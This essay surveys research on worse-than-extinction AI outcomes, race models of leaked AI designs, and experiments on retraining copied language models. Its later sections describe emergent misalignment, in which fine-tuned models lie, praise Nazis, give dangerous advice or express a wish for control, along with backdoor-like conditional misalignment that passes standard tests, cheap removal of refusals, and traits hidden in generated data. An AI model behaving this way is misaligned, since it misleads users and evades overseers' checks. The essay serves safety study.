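The usual example of a non-friendly AI kills everyone while filling the universe with paperclips. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for any AI that would bring about something worse. Suppose a machine contains an exact function *V* that scores every outcome by true human values, and acts to maximise *V*. If something changes *V* to −*V*, the machine pursues the outcome people would hate most just as hard. A paperclip maximiser with a reversed goal would only avoid paperclips. Arbital therefore recommends keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce such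 an outcome.

Someone could also cause the change deliberately. An AI that knows *V* also knows the lowest point of *V*, and so which threat would work best against the AI. Someone who could extort such an AI would have a reason to make that threat, which could make it more likely that somebody carries it out. A leaked copy of *V* would give anyone who could read it the same information.

Designers could add a decoy to an AI's goals to make a reversed copy less dangerous, but Arbital explains why one version of this fails. In that version, the designers replace *V* with *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* makes a meaningless event, such as the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain long code on it, the worst thing that can happen. A reversed AI would then fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But an AI with the goal *U* could work out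 that nobody would ever produce the paper if its goals didn't mention it, so it would leave *W* out of any successor it built. A revised decoy would use a harmless event that was going to happen occasionally anyway, with a weight small enough that the AI didn't spend all its effort preventing it.

Arbital favors leaving the dangerous information out. An early AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect that its operators hadn't approved. If it had to learn from examples, people would put the same "bad" label on death and on everything worse. Reversing its goals could still lead it to kill everyone, but it wouldn't contain a description of anything worse to aim for. This approach rules out general learning of human values for an early system, so it conflicts with Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to have an AI work out what humanity would want.

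Arbital argues for keeping an AI's design far from any that would cause outcomes worse than extinction, even though an AI strong enough to save the world is always close to one that would destroy it. Its reason is that too many designs would cause ordinary extinction to stay far from them all, while few would cause something worse. Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) similarly argues for work on the worst outcomes because avoiding some of them is easier than achieving one very specific best outcome.

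Brian Tomasik develops the argument on his website, Reducing Suffering. Besides the reversed goal, he describes an AI that is asked to fill space with happy minds but slightly misunderstands happiness and creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness. He expects this to involve far less suffering than a reversed goal, because the AI isn't aiming at suffering, but it could happen only if someone had tried to teach the AI about happiness. As an everyday example, he cites an aide in Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign who meant to call a hackers' email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which did harm that typing gibberish would not have done.

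Tomasik reasons that the risk of a near miss is roughly zero if nobody does alignment research, because no AI then comes close to human values. The risk is also zero if the research succeeds perfectly, and it peaks somewhere in between. He doesn't discuss leaks, but a leaked, unfinished design could put its recipient near that peak, and so could a finished design that somebody alters without understanding it.

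He also gives a rough calculation, which he calls simplistic. He assumes that the future would normally contain a fraction *f* of the greatest possible amount of suffering, and sets *f* at one in a million for illustration. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can then prevent at most *f*, whereas a reversal produces the full amount. If the probability of reversal is *p*, the concern does more harm than good on average once *p* exceeds *f*. The calculation also assumes that the goal is to minimise something rare. People who want to maximise something rare, such as happiness, would lose little from a reversal that merely removes it.

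The reversal scenario requires that human values fit into one consistent function, that the AI represents it explicitly, and that a small error can reverse it while leaving the AI's skills intact. Today's networks contain no such function with a sign to flip. But the rewards used in training do have signs, and at least one developer has reversed one by accident. Tomasik suggests error-correcting memory, sanity checks, and independent teams that each specify the goal. These are good safeguards against accidents, but whoever controls a copy could remove them. Few thieves would want the worst outcome for everybody, though, so the danger from deliberate reversal is mainly extortion.

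Readers of the Arbital page raised two objections to leaving the information out. The first is that an AI that can't distinguish death from something worse would be indifferent when choosing between them, and would not help a dying person who begged to die. The second is that it may be impossible to learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since valuing a thing means preferring it to something else. Arbital's single "bad" label partly answers the second objection, but the first still applies to it.

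Tomasik himself isn't sure that near misses are worse overall, because an AI that nearly understood people might at least avoid causing the most extreme agony. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid simulating suffering minds if doing so helped with its calculations. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that a superintelligence could help prevent suffering on this scale as well as cause it, so an AI without detailed human values might lack the motive to help.

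The argument about misuse also applies to Arbital's solution. An AI that doesn't know what people value, and causes only the large effects its operators approve, depends on those operators to approve the right ones, and anyone who steals it becomes its operator.

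## Models of a race in which a design has leaked

A leak can make an AI disaster more likely even if the recipient never changes the system's goals. The original developer may notice that its lead has shrunk and respond by spending less time on safety. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this pressure. The models cover technology races in general rather than leaks, but they include variables that a leak would change, such as how far ahead the leader is and how many teams are able to compete.

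Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave an early version of the argument by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the second, the Soviet Union, had benefited from extensive espionage inside the Manhattan Project. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of a few months could matter much more in AI. If advanced AI greatly speeds up research, a country that gets it slightly early could be many generations of technology ahead before its rivals start. The winner would keep most of the benefits while everyone shared the risk of an accident, so each competitor would be tempted to take more risk than is good for humanity.

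### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a simple model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI is a success; otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

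Each team values its own successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's successful AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by *D*. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower can let it win. The AI then succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected value of just under *s* − *D*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

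*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as *D*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. A lower level would only add risk, so the leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. This matches the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, where *D* is the gap between the top two teams, however many others there are.

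For example, suppose *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4. The leader chooses *s* = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If a leak then halves the lead to 0.2, the leader has to cut *s* to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. The leader still wins, so all of the added risk comes from its cut in *s*, and the leaked design may be no more dangerous than before.

The same leak does different amounts of harm at different levels of enmity. These numbers are also illustrative:

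| Enmity *e* | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.4 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

The biggest increase comes at 0.4, where the old lead was just enough for complete safety. When the teams are friendlier, the leader can lose half its lead and still take every precaution.

The risk also depends on whether the leader finds out. Suppose a rival secretly steals enough to halve the lead, with *e* still at 0.5. The leader thinks it is 0.4 ahead and keeps *s* at 0.8. The thief can now win by setting its own safety level just below 0.6, so the chance of disaster is about 40%, compared with 60% when both teams know about the theft. But the thief then has the AI, which may be worse for reasons outside the model.

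If a leak removes the lead completely, *D* and *s* are both 0, which makes disaster certain at any enmity above 0. This is hard to believe as a prediction. It follows from the assumption that the highest score always wins, so two equal teams can keep cutting their precautions slightly below each other's until neither has any left.

### More teams and better information

To work out the risk before anyone knows who is ahead, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than skimping on safety, and in every version of the model it lowers the risk. They compare three situations. No team knows any capabilities, not even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all of them. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

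| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. A team without this information has to choose one safety level for every situation, and cutting it adds risk in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, can cut safety only when doing so helps it win. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everybody's depends on the enmity between them and on *μ*.

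Extra teams usually add risk, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. In that case, only the weakest teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

A public leak could change several of these quantities at once. It could bring in teams that previously had no chance, and it would show everyone roughly what the leader can do. It would also make the teams' capabilities more alike, which has much the same effect as lowering *μ*. For two fully informed teams with an enmity of 0.5, lowering *μ* from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

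Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless include sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. Sharing files could therefore have the opposite effect from having them stolen. If the leader in the two-team example halves its lead by sharing files, and this lowers *e* from 0.5 to 0.2, it can choose complete safety. If a thief takes the same files and *e* rises to 0.8, the chance of disaster is 75%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity and *μ* are low and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher, though they warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

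### From a research lead to a hardware race

*Racing to the Precipice* represents capability as a single number. For modern AI, it helps to split capability into hardware and methods. "Effective compute" is the amount of hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer's methods get out of each unit of hardware.

Suppose one developer has methods six times as efficient as its rival's, and the rival has four times as much hardware. The first developer has 6 units of effective compute to the rival's 4, so it leads by a factor of 1.5. If its methods leak and the rival adopts them, the rival has 24 units and leads by a factor of 4. Once both developers use the same methods, the lead depends only on who has more hardware, and no longer on whose research is better.

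The first developer also loses the lead it could have used for safety. With a lead of 1.5, it could give up a third of its effective compute for safety and still be level with the rival. After the leak, it is behind even if it gives up none.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) helps to judge whether a factor of six is realistic. It combined the results of 38 standard tests to put 179 AI models on one scale of capability, then estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability was falling. That estimate required knowing how much capability improves with compute alone, and the study found enough data for this in only three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes.

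Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Two of the Llama families give estimates of about 4 and 5, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods at each date, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. They didn't have enough data to test whether progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, so they assumed that it is.

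The developer in the example is therefore about a year ahead in its methods, on the central estimate. If a year of progress were worth only a factor of 3, the rival would have been ahead before the leak because of its hardware. If it were worth a factor of 40, the developer would lose a tenfold lead. In every case, the rival is four times ahead after the leak, provided that it can use everything it receives.

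A real leak would probably give a rival less than a full year's factor. The estimate covers all improvements in methods and data, including published ones that rivals can already use. Ho and colleagues also thought that several leading developers were probably within a few months of each other in overall capability. At a factor of 6 a year, four months of progress is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much hardware. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a step as large as one generation of GPT models has in recent years taken about a thousand times more effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, even a sixfold gain is about a quarter of that step. That might be enough for a close rival to take the lead, but it wouldn't be enough for a beginner.

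In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American company's model early in 2027. The theft narrows the American lead, but China stays behind because it has less hardware. The theft also adds to the sense on both sides that they are in an arms race. The scenario is fiction written to explore how a fast AI race might unfold, so it is not evidence that such a theft would happen or have these effects.

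### When software is the bottleneck

The value of a leak also depends on how much hardware already exists that could use the leaked idea. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular argument that cheap computers as powerful as a human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. In his summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg identifies the argument's weak point as the step from good hardware to good software.

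Sandberg thought faster computers had helped a good deal with some tasks, such as chess and computer vision. But since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, while machine intelligence had not improved as dramatically. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that people had to do one after another. If so, ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten years.

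If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford. They will have little left over to run extra copies, so further progress can be only about as fast as people can add hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers keep improving while researchers search for the missing insight, so when someone finds it, there is already far more hardware than one AI needs. The builders can immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger version. Shulman and Sandberg call this surplus a "hardware overhang" and expect a sudden takeoff if it exists. Salamon (2011) makes a similar point and adds that software, unlike a human expert, can be copied.

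Sandberg's summary doesn't discuss leaks, but its argument implies that a leak would matter most if software is the bottleneck. If hardware is the bottleneck, a leaked insight helps only the few organisations with computers close to the largest in the world. With a software bottleneck, the insight is all that anyone lacks, so people with ordinary resources may be able to use it at once. The leak would also come at a particularly dangerous time, because Sandberg expected a sudden takeoff to leave little time to make the AI safe and to give a strong advantage to whoever moved first.

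Training a leading model now takes so many chips that a leaked training method looks much more like the hardware-limited case. With stolen weights, however, a government or company that has a large data centre but a weaker model would have a small hardware overhang, because it could run many copies of the stolen model straight away.

An old design also moves towards the software-limited case over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year, a training run that needed the world's largest data centre would need one thirty-sixth of that compute two years later. Dozens of companies might then be able to use a leaked design that only two or three could use at first.

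### When the leaked design makes safety cheap

A leaked design could also lower the risk if it shows people how to make an AI safe while giving up little in the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, complete safety always takes one unit off a team's score. If it took off *k* units instead, the score would be *c* − *ks*. The follower would then have to cut its safety to just below *s* − *D*/*k* to overtake, and the same reasoning as before would give *s* = *D*/(*ke*). Halving *k* would therefore mean the leader can be twice as safe, up to the limit of 1.

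A safety institute outside the race might develop a new design that leaks to both teams. If the new ideas made some of the leader's own work less valuable, the lead might fall from 0.4 to 0.2. If *k* also falls by half, the chance of disaster stays at 20%, and if *k* falls to a quarter, the leader can take full precautions and still stay ahead. The leak lowers the risk when it reduces *k*, the safety penalty, by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Such a reduction would fit Yudkowsky's early hope that friendliness would take little extra effort. Bostrom's safe AI, which is a hundred times slower, would meet the condition only if the design greatly reduced that slowdown.

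The result is less encouraging if the leak comes from the leader. Suppose the leader has a method with a *k* of 0.5 and is 0.4 ahead, while the follower has a *k* of 1. The leader can choose complete safety, because the follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.1, and it would rather let the leader win. If the method leaks and the lead halves, both teams have a *k* of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 20%. Because safety now slows the follower less, overtaking becomes more attractive, and the leader has to take more risk to stay in front. In a less predictable race, where the follower sometimes wins anyway, making the follower safer could be worth the added risk.

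### Rivals that can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can wait and learn, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose how safe to be only once. In each period, a state can hold off or deploy any version of a dangerous technology that its knowledge allows. The most powerful of these versions is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows at random times, so a state that is behind can catch up. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology with no danger.

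Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. In the safest of the possible equilibria, both states deploy the most powerful version available to them at every stage if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed. Between about 17% and 20%, the weaker state can hold back until it catches up. Above about 20%, the leader can wait as well. Safety research that reduced the danger from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster, because both states would stop holding back. Further safety improvements would lower that chance again.

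Because of this "risk compensation", a leak could do harm even if it contains only safety research. A cautious rival that obtained a partial safety method might deploy a technology it would otherwise have left alone. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or should work on making a less powerful version safer. They expect safety improvements to help more when enmity is high, since hostile states may already be using their most dangerous technology.

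They also find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. A state that is far behind has little reason to gamble, because it would probably lose anyway. A state that is closer and desperate to win may deploy a poorly understood system because that is its best chance. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. So when enmity is high and the weaker state is fairly capable, a leak that closes the gap can reduce the risk. But when enmity is moderate or the weaker state has little chance, catching up makes that state more willing to deploy, which increases the risk.

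In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position possible. The models differ mainly in what a team gains by holding back. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that takes more care than its score allows loses. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that waits may still win later with a safer system, and it is more likely to wait if it isn't behind. How a leak affects safety therefore depends partly on whether the developers think they could still win after waiting.

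Stafford and colleagues consider what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. Equal knowledge might make bitter rivals more careful, but openness could also turn harmless laggards into capable competitors, which might greatly increase the risk. Extra competitors would make waiting less attractive. A state that expected to lose its secrets soon would also have a reason to use its advantage while it lasted, so even the fear of a leak could encourage a developer to rush.

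In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance makes a larger difference to the chance of winning. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' race is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins, and they find that private knowledge is at least as safe as public knowledge when enmity is at its maximum.

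This matters after a theft because the victim may know that something was stolen but not how much the thief can do with it. The same paper cites earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability and too little into safety. A victim that assumed the worst could make that mistake even if the stolen files were nearly useless.

A leak could also remove a way of ending the race by agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the weaker side gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact without anyone enforcing it, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only for certain sizes of the gap between them. If the weaker side has already stolen those discoveries, the leader has less to offer.

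### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured enmity between AI developers or worked out what a lead of 0.4 would look like in a real company, so the percentages in these models can't be used as forecasts. They are useful for showing which assumptions make a leak more or less harmful. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements, including uncertain capabilities, different levels of enmity between different pairs of teams, and uncertainty about how safe a system really is.

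These models leave out uncertainty about safety, which could matter a great deal. Each team chooses an exact probability of success and gets it. A real developer that has taken every precaution may still have made a mistake, such as the false proof of Friendliness that Wei Dai worried about. Anyone who copied its design would copy the mistake too, so two careful teams could fail for the same reason.

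In the models, any AI that avoids a disaster also counts as a success. Harm from the owner's intentions enters only through *e*, which both Armstrong and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues limit so that nobody considers a rival's victory worse than a disaster. This excludes fanatics who would rather destroy everything than lose, and most of the danger from a tyrant with a perfectly controllable AI. Including that danger would make a theft look worse than it does in the two-team example, particularly when the thief wins.

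Readers on LessWrong pointed out other omissions in a discussion titled *AI arms race*. One suggested adding a government regulator. Another thought that an AI might have to be safe in at least some respects to work well in the real world, which would give even a reckless team a reason to take some precautions. That would lower the safety cost described above, at least for the kinds of safety that customers notice.

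The calculations about leaks also assume that a recipient can use a stolen design immediately. In practice, the recipient may lack something else it needs, such as chips if export controls limit its supply. If it needs a year to put the design to work, the developer keeps some of its lead during that year. Recorded cases of copying between rivals are a better guide to the length of that delay than any of these models.

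## Experiments on changing the values of a copied model

People who worry about a leaked friendly AI assume that whoever receives the design can remove or replace the goals its designers intended. No friendly AI exists to test this on, but researchers have retrained language models towards bad behaviour, sometimes by accident. They have also trained models on each other's outputs to see which traits carry over, and tried to build models that resist retraining.

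Removing a restraint is the easiest change. People have repeatedly retrained models with available weights, at low cost, to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the extra risks of open-weight models. But this retraining doesn't give a model a new goal. The model still tries to do what its user asks, so these cases don't show what happens when someone trains a model towards a bad goal.

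### A reward with the wrong sign

OpenAI did this by accident in 2019 while developing an early version of learning from human feedback, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers gave GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, excerpts from books to continue. Human labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers trained GPT-2 on the second model's scores. With only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's continuations to the original's almost nine times out of ten.

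The training maximised a reward of roughly

*R* = *r* − *βK*,

where *r* is the second model's score, *K* measures how far the writing has moved away from the original model's, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving away. Without the penalty, the model finds meaningless strings of words that happen to score well.

During one reorganisation of the code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of *R* gives −*r* + *βK*, which favours low scores but also gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues report that the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The penalty's two flips apparently cancelled out, so the model was maximising −*r* − *βK*, which favours fluent text with the lowest possible score. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep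 during the training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop the process, like the cord workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

The accident is a small real example of the reversed goal in the near-miss argument. The second model had to learn what people disliked to steer GPT-2 away from it, and the wrong sign steered GPT-2 toward it instead. GPT-2 stayed fluent, so the training could direct the same skill toward what people liked or disliked. In the forum post *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the writer had assumed that outcomes worse than death would need something like a negative miracle, but began to doubt this after reading about the bug.

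GPT-2 was very far from a friendly AI. It wrote 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the "values" in the scoring model amounted to scoring cheerful prose highly. The worst it could do was write an obscene paragraph. The bug was also in the training code, so the model never had good goals that somebody then reversed. The scoring model was a separate network from the one that wrote the text, so a thief who took only the text-writing network would not get an explicit description of what people liked and disliked, but one who took the whole design would.

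### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general, which they called "emergent misalignment". They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, on about 6,000 programming requests. In each example, the assistant supplied code with security holes that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. The retrained model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the finding was published had not expected it at all.

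The best-known result of the original experiment is a rate of about 20% misaligned answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The comparison with secure code is stronger evidence. Models fine-tuned on the same kind of task with secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues also did not find the effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

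Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field they made separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any of the wrong sets produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

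Two of Wang and colleagues' variations matter for a thief. In one, they repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before training on the bad advice, this version misbehaved in a few narrow areas but showed no general malice. Afterwards, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training, so a thief with a copy from before refusal training would face the same side effect. In the other, they produced the effect with reinforcement learning, showing the model no bad examples and only giving it a higher reward when its own answers were wrong.

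### Why it might happen

In Wang and colleagues' explanation, a model learns to imitate unpleasant people during pre-training because it is trained on a great deal of text by and about them. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens anything that makes bad advice more likely, including this imitation, so the model also becomes more likely to do the other bad things such people do.

To test this, they used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns, and compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The pattern that most strongly influenced misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Some of the models they trained by reinforcement learning mentioned a "bad boy"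 persona in their written reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening single patterns in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for the text that best matched these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked parts of the network by their involvement in the misbehaviour, and three of the top five were the same in every separately retrained model.

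The explanation isn't settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing accounts are based on different models, data and training set-ups, so nobody can yet test them against each other. The misbehaviour also varies with the training data. Wang and colleagues' models trained on insecure code more often expressed a wish for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations.

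If the persona account is right, it changes one part of the older argument. Yudkowsky expected most people to fail at specifying a goal for an AI, and a thief would have had to specify one from scratch. On the persona account, a trained network already contains rough versions of many characters, some of them malicious, and a few thousand examples can bring one out. This makes it easy to get a bad character, but not necessarily one that reliably serves the thief.

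### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger replication, collecting more than a million responses to 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. For each model, they measured the difference between the secure and insecure versions to separate the effect of the insecure code from the degradation that any fine-tuning can cause.

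GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models, each with more than 200 billion weights, did so in both training runs. Three others did so in only one run. In most cases the model had learned nearly all of the narrow task before it began to misbehave elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs by stopping the training early, while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

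Training on bad medical advice gave much less reassuring results. All 12 models became more misaligned, the change began early, and stopping training early could not prevent it while keeping 90% of the skill. This is partly because several of the test sentences were about people's safety, which was also the subject of the training. Larger models were again more affected, and the link with size was even stronger than for code. But Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reached a 40% misalignment rate in a model with only 14 billion weights.

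Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success separating the narrow lesson from the broad one. They varied the training schedule, looking for runs that fitted the narrow examples equally well but stayed better aligned overall, and found no strong cases. This is consistent with the results on early stopping, because a model whose training stops early fits its examples less closely, but it suggests that the final gains in fit come with a considerable loss of overall alignment.

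*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training did produce misalignment, but that the size of the change depended heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but when the researchers evened out the length of the responses, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Some of the published rates of misalignment may therefore reflect surface features of the training sets as well as any change in the models' values.

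### What someone retraining a copy would get

These experiments suggest that someone who retrains a copied model for one bad purpose, such as planting security holes in software, might get a model that also lies to them and gives them dangerous advice. Neither the original developer nor the thief would have chosen that result, which resembles the failure Yudkowsky expected of most people who try to give an AI a goal.

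A thief can reduce the risk of emergent misalignment by stopping training early, and a careful misuser has as much reason to do so as a careful company. The risk is therefore greater with careless recipients than with skilled ones. Even when 20% of the model's answers are misaligned, the other 80% are normal, which makes it an unreliable assistant. The experiments don't show a system working steadily towards a harmful end.

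However, the recipient may not notice the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the test questions both on their own, as is standard, and with an added instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made the prompt look a little like the training data.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
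|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

They found the same pattern with recipes. When a fifth of the training set was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest was harmless, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

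This also makes it harder to repair a copy. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and the models passed the standard test but still misbehaved when the prompt contained hints of code. So a company that builds a product on a model of unknown history could retrain it, find nothing wrong in tests, and still have a model that somebody else had corrupted.

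### Whether values travel with copied outputs

When someone copies a model through its outputs, the copy's values must come from those outputs or from the copier's own training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that outputs can convey more than is apparent from reading them. They called this effect "subliminal learning", and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a teacher model some trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They then ask it to do something unrelated, such as continue a series of numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the results. The numbers contain no mention of cats, but the student sometimes shows the same preference when asked about animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student's answer as "Purrfect!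 Cats, of course!" Schreiber and Goldstein cite the same work as evidence that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student.

The effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student come from the same original model. A plausible reason is that two descendants of one network still store things in much the same way, so an adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also makes its other behavior more like the teacher's. Networks that different companies trained separately lack this similarity, so a rival with its own base model would usually not pick up any hidden traits, good or bad. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* also cites work from 2026 in which traits did pass between different models when the questions covered a wide range of subjects. A rival who wanted to copy a model's general abilities would probably ask a similarly wide range of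 questions.

The condition is easier to meet after a leak of weights. Suppose two groups hold the same leaked model, and one retrains its copy for a harmful purpose and shares data generated by that copy. If the other group trains its own copy on the data, that copy could pick up some of the same behaviour. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits survived paraphrasing of the text, and warns that filtering by meaning may not be enough to control what a model trained on the data inherits.

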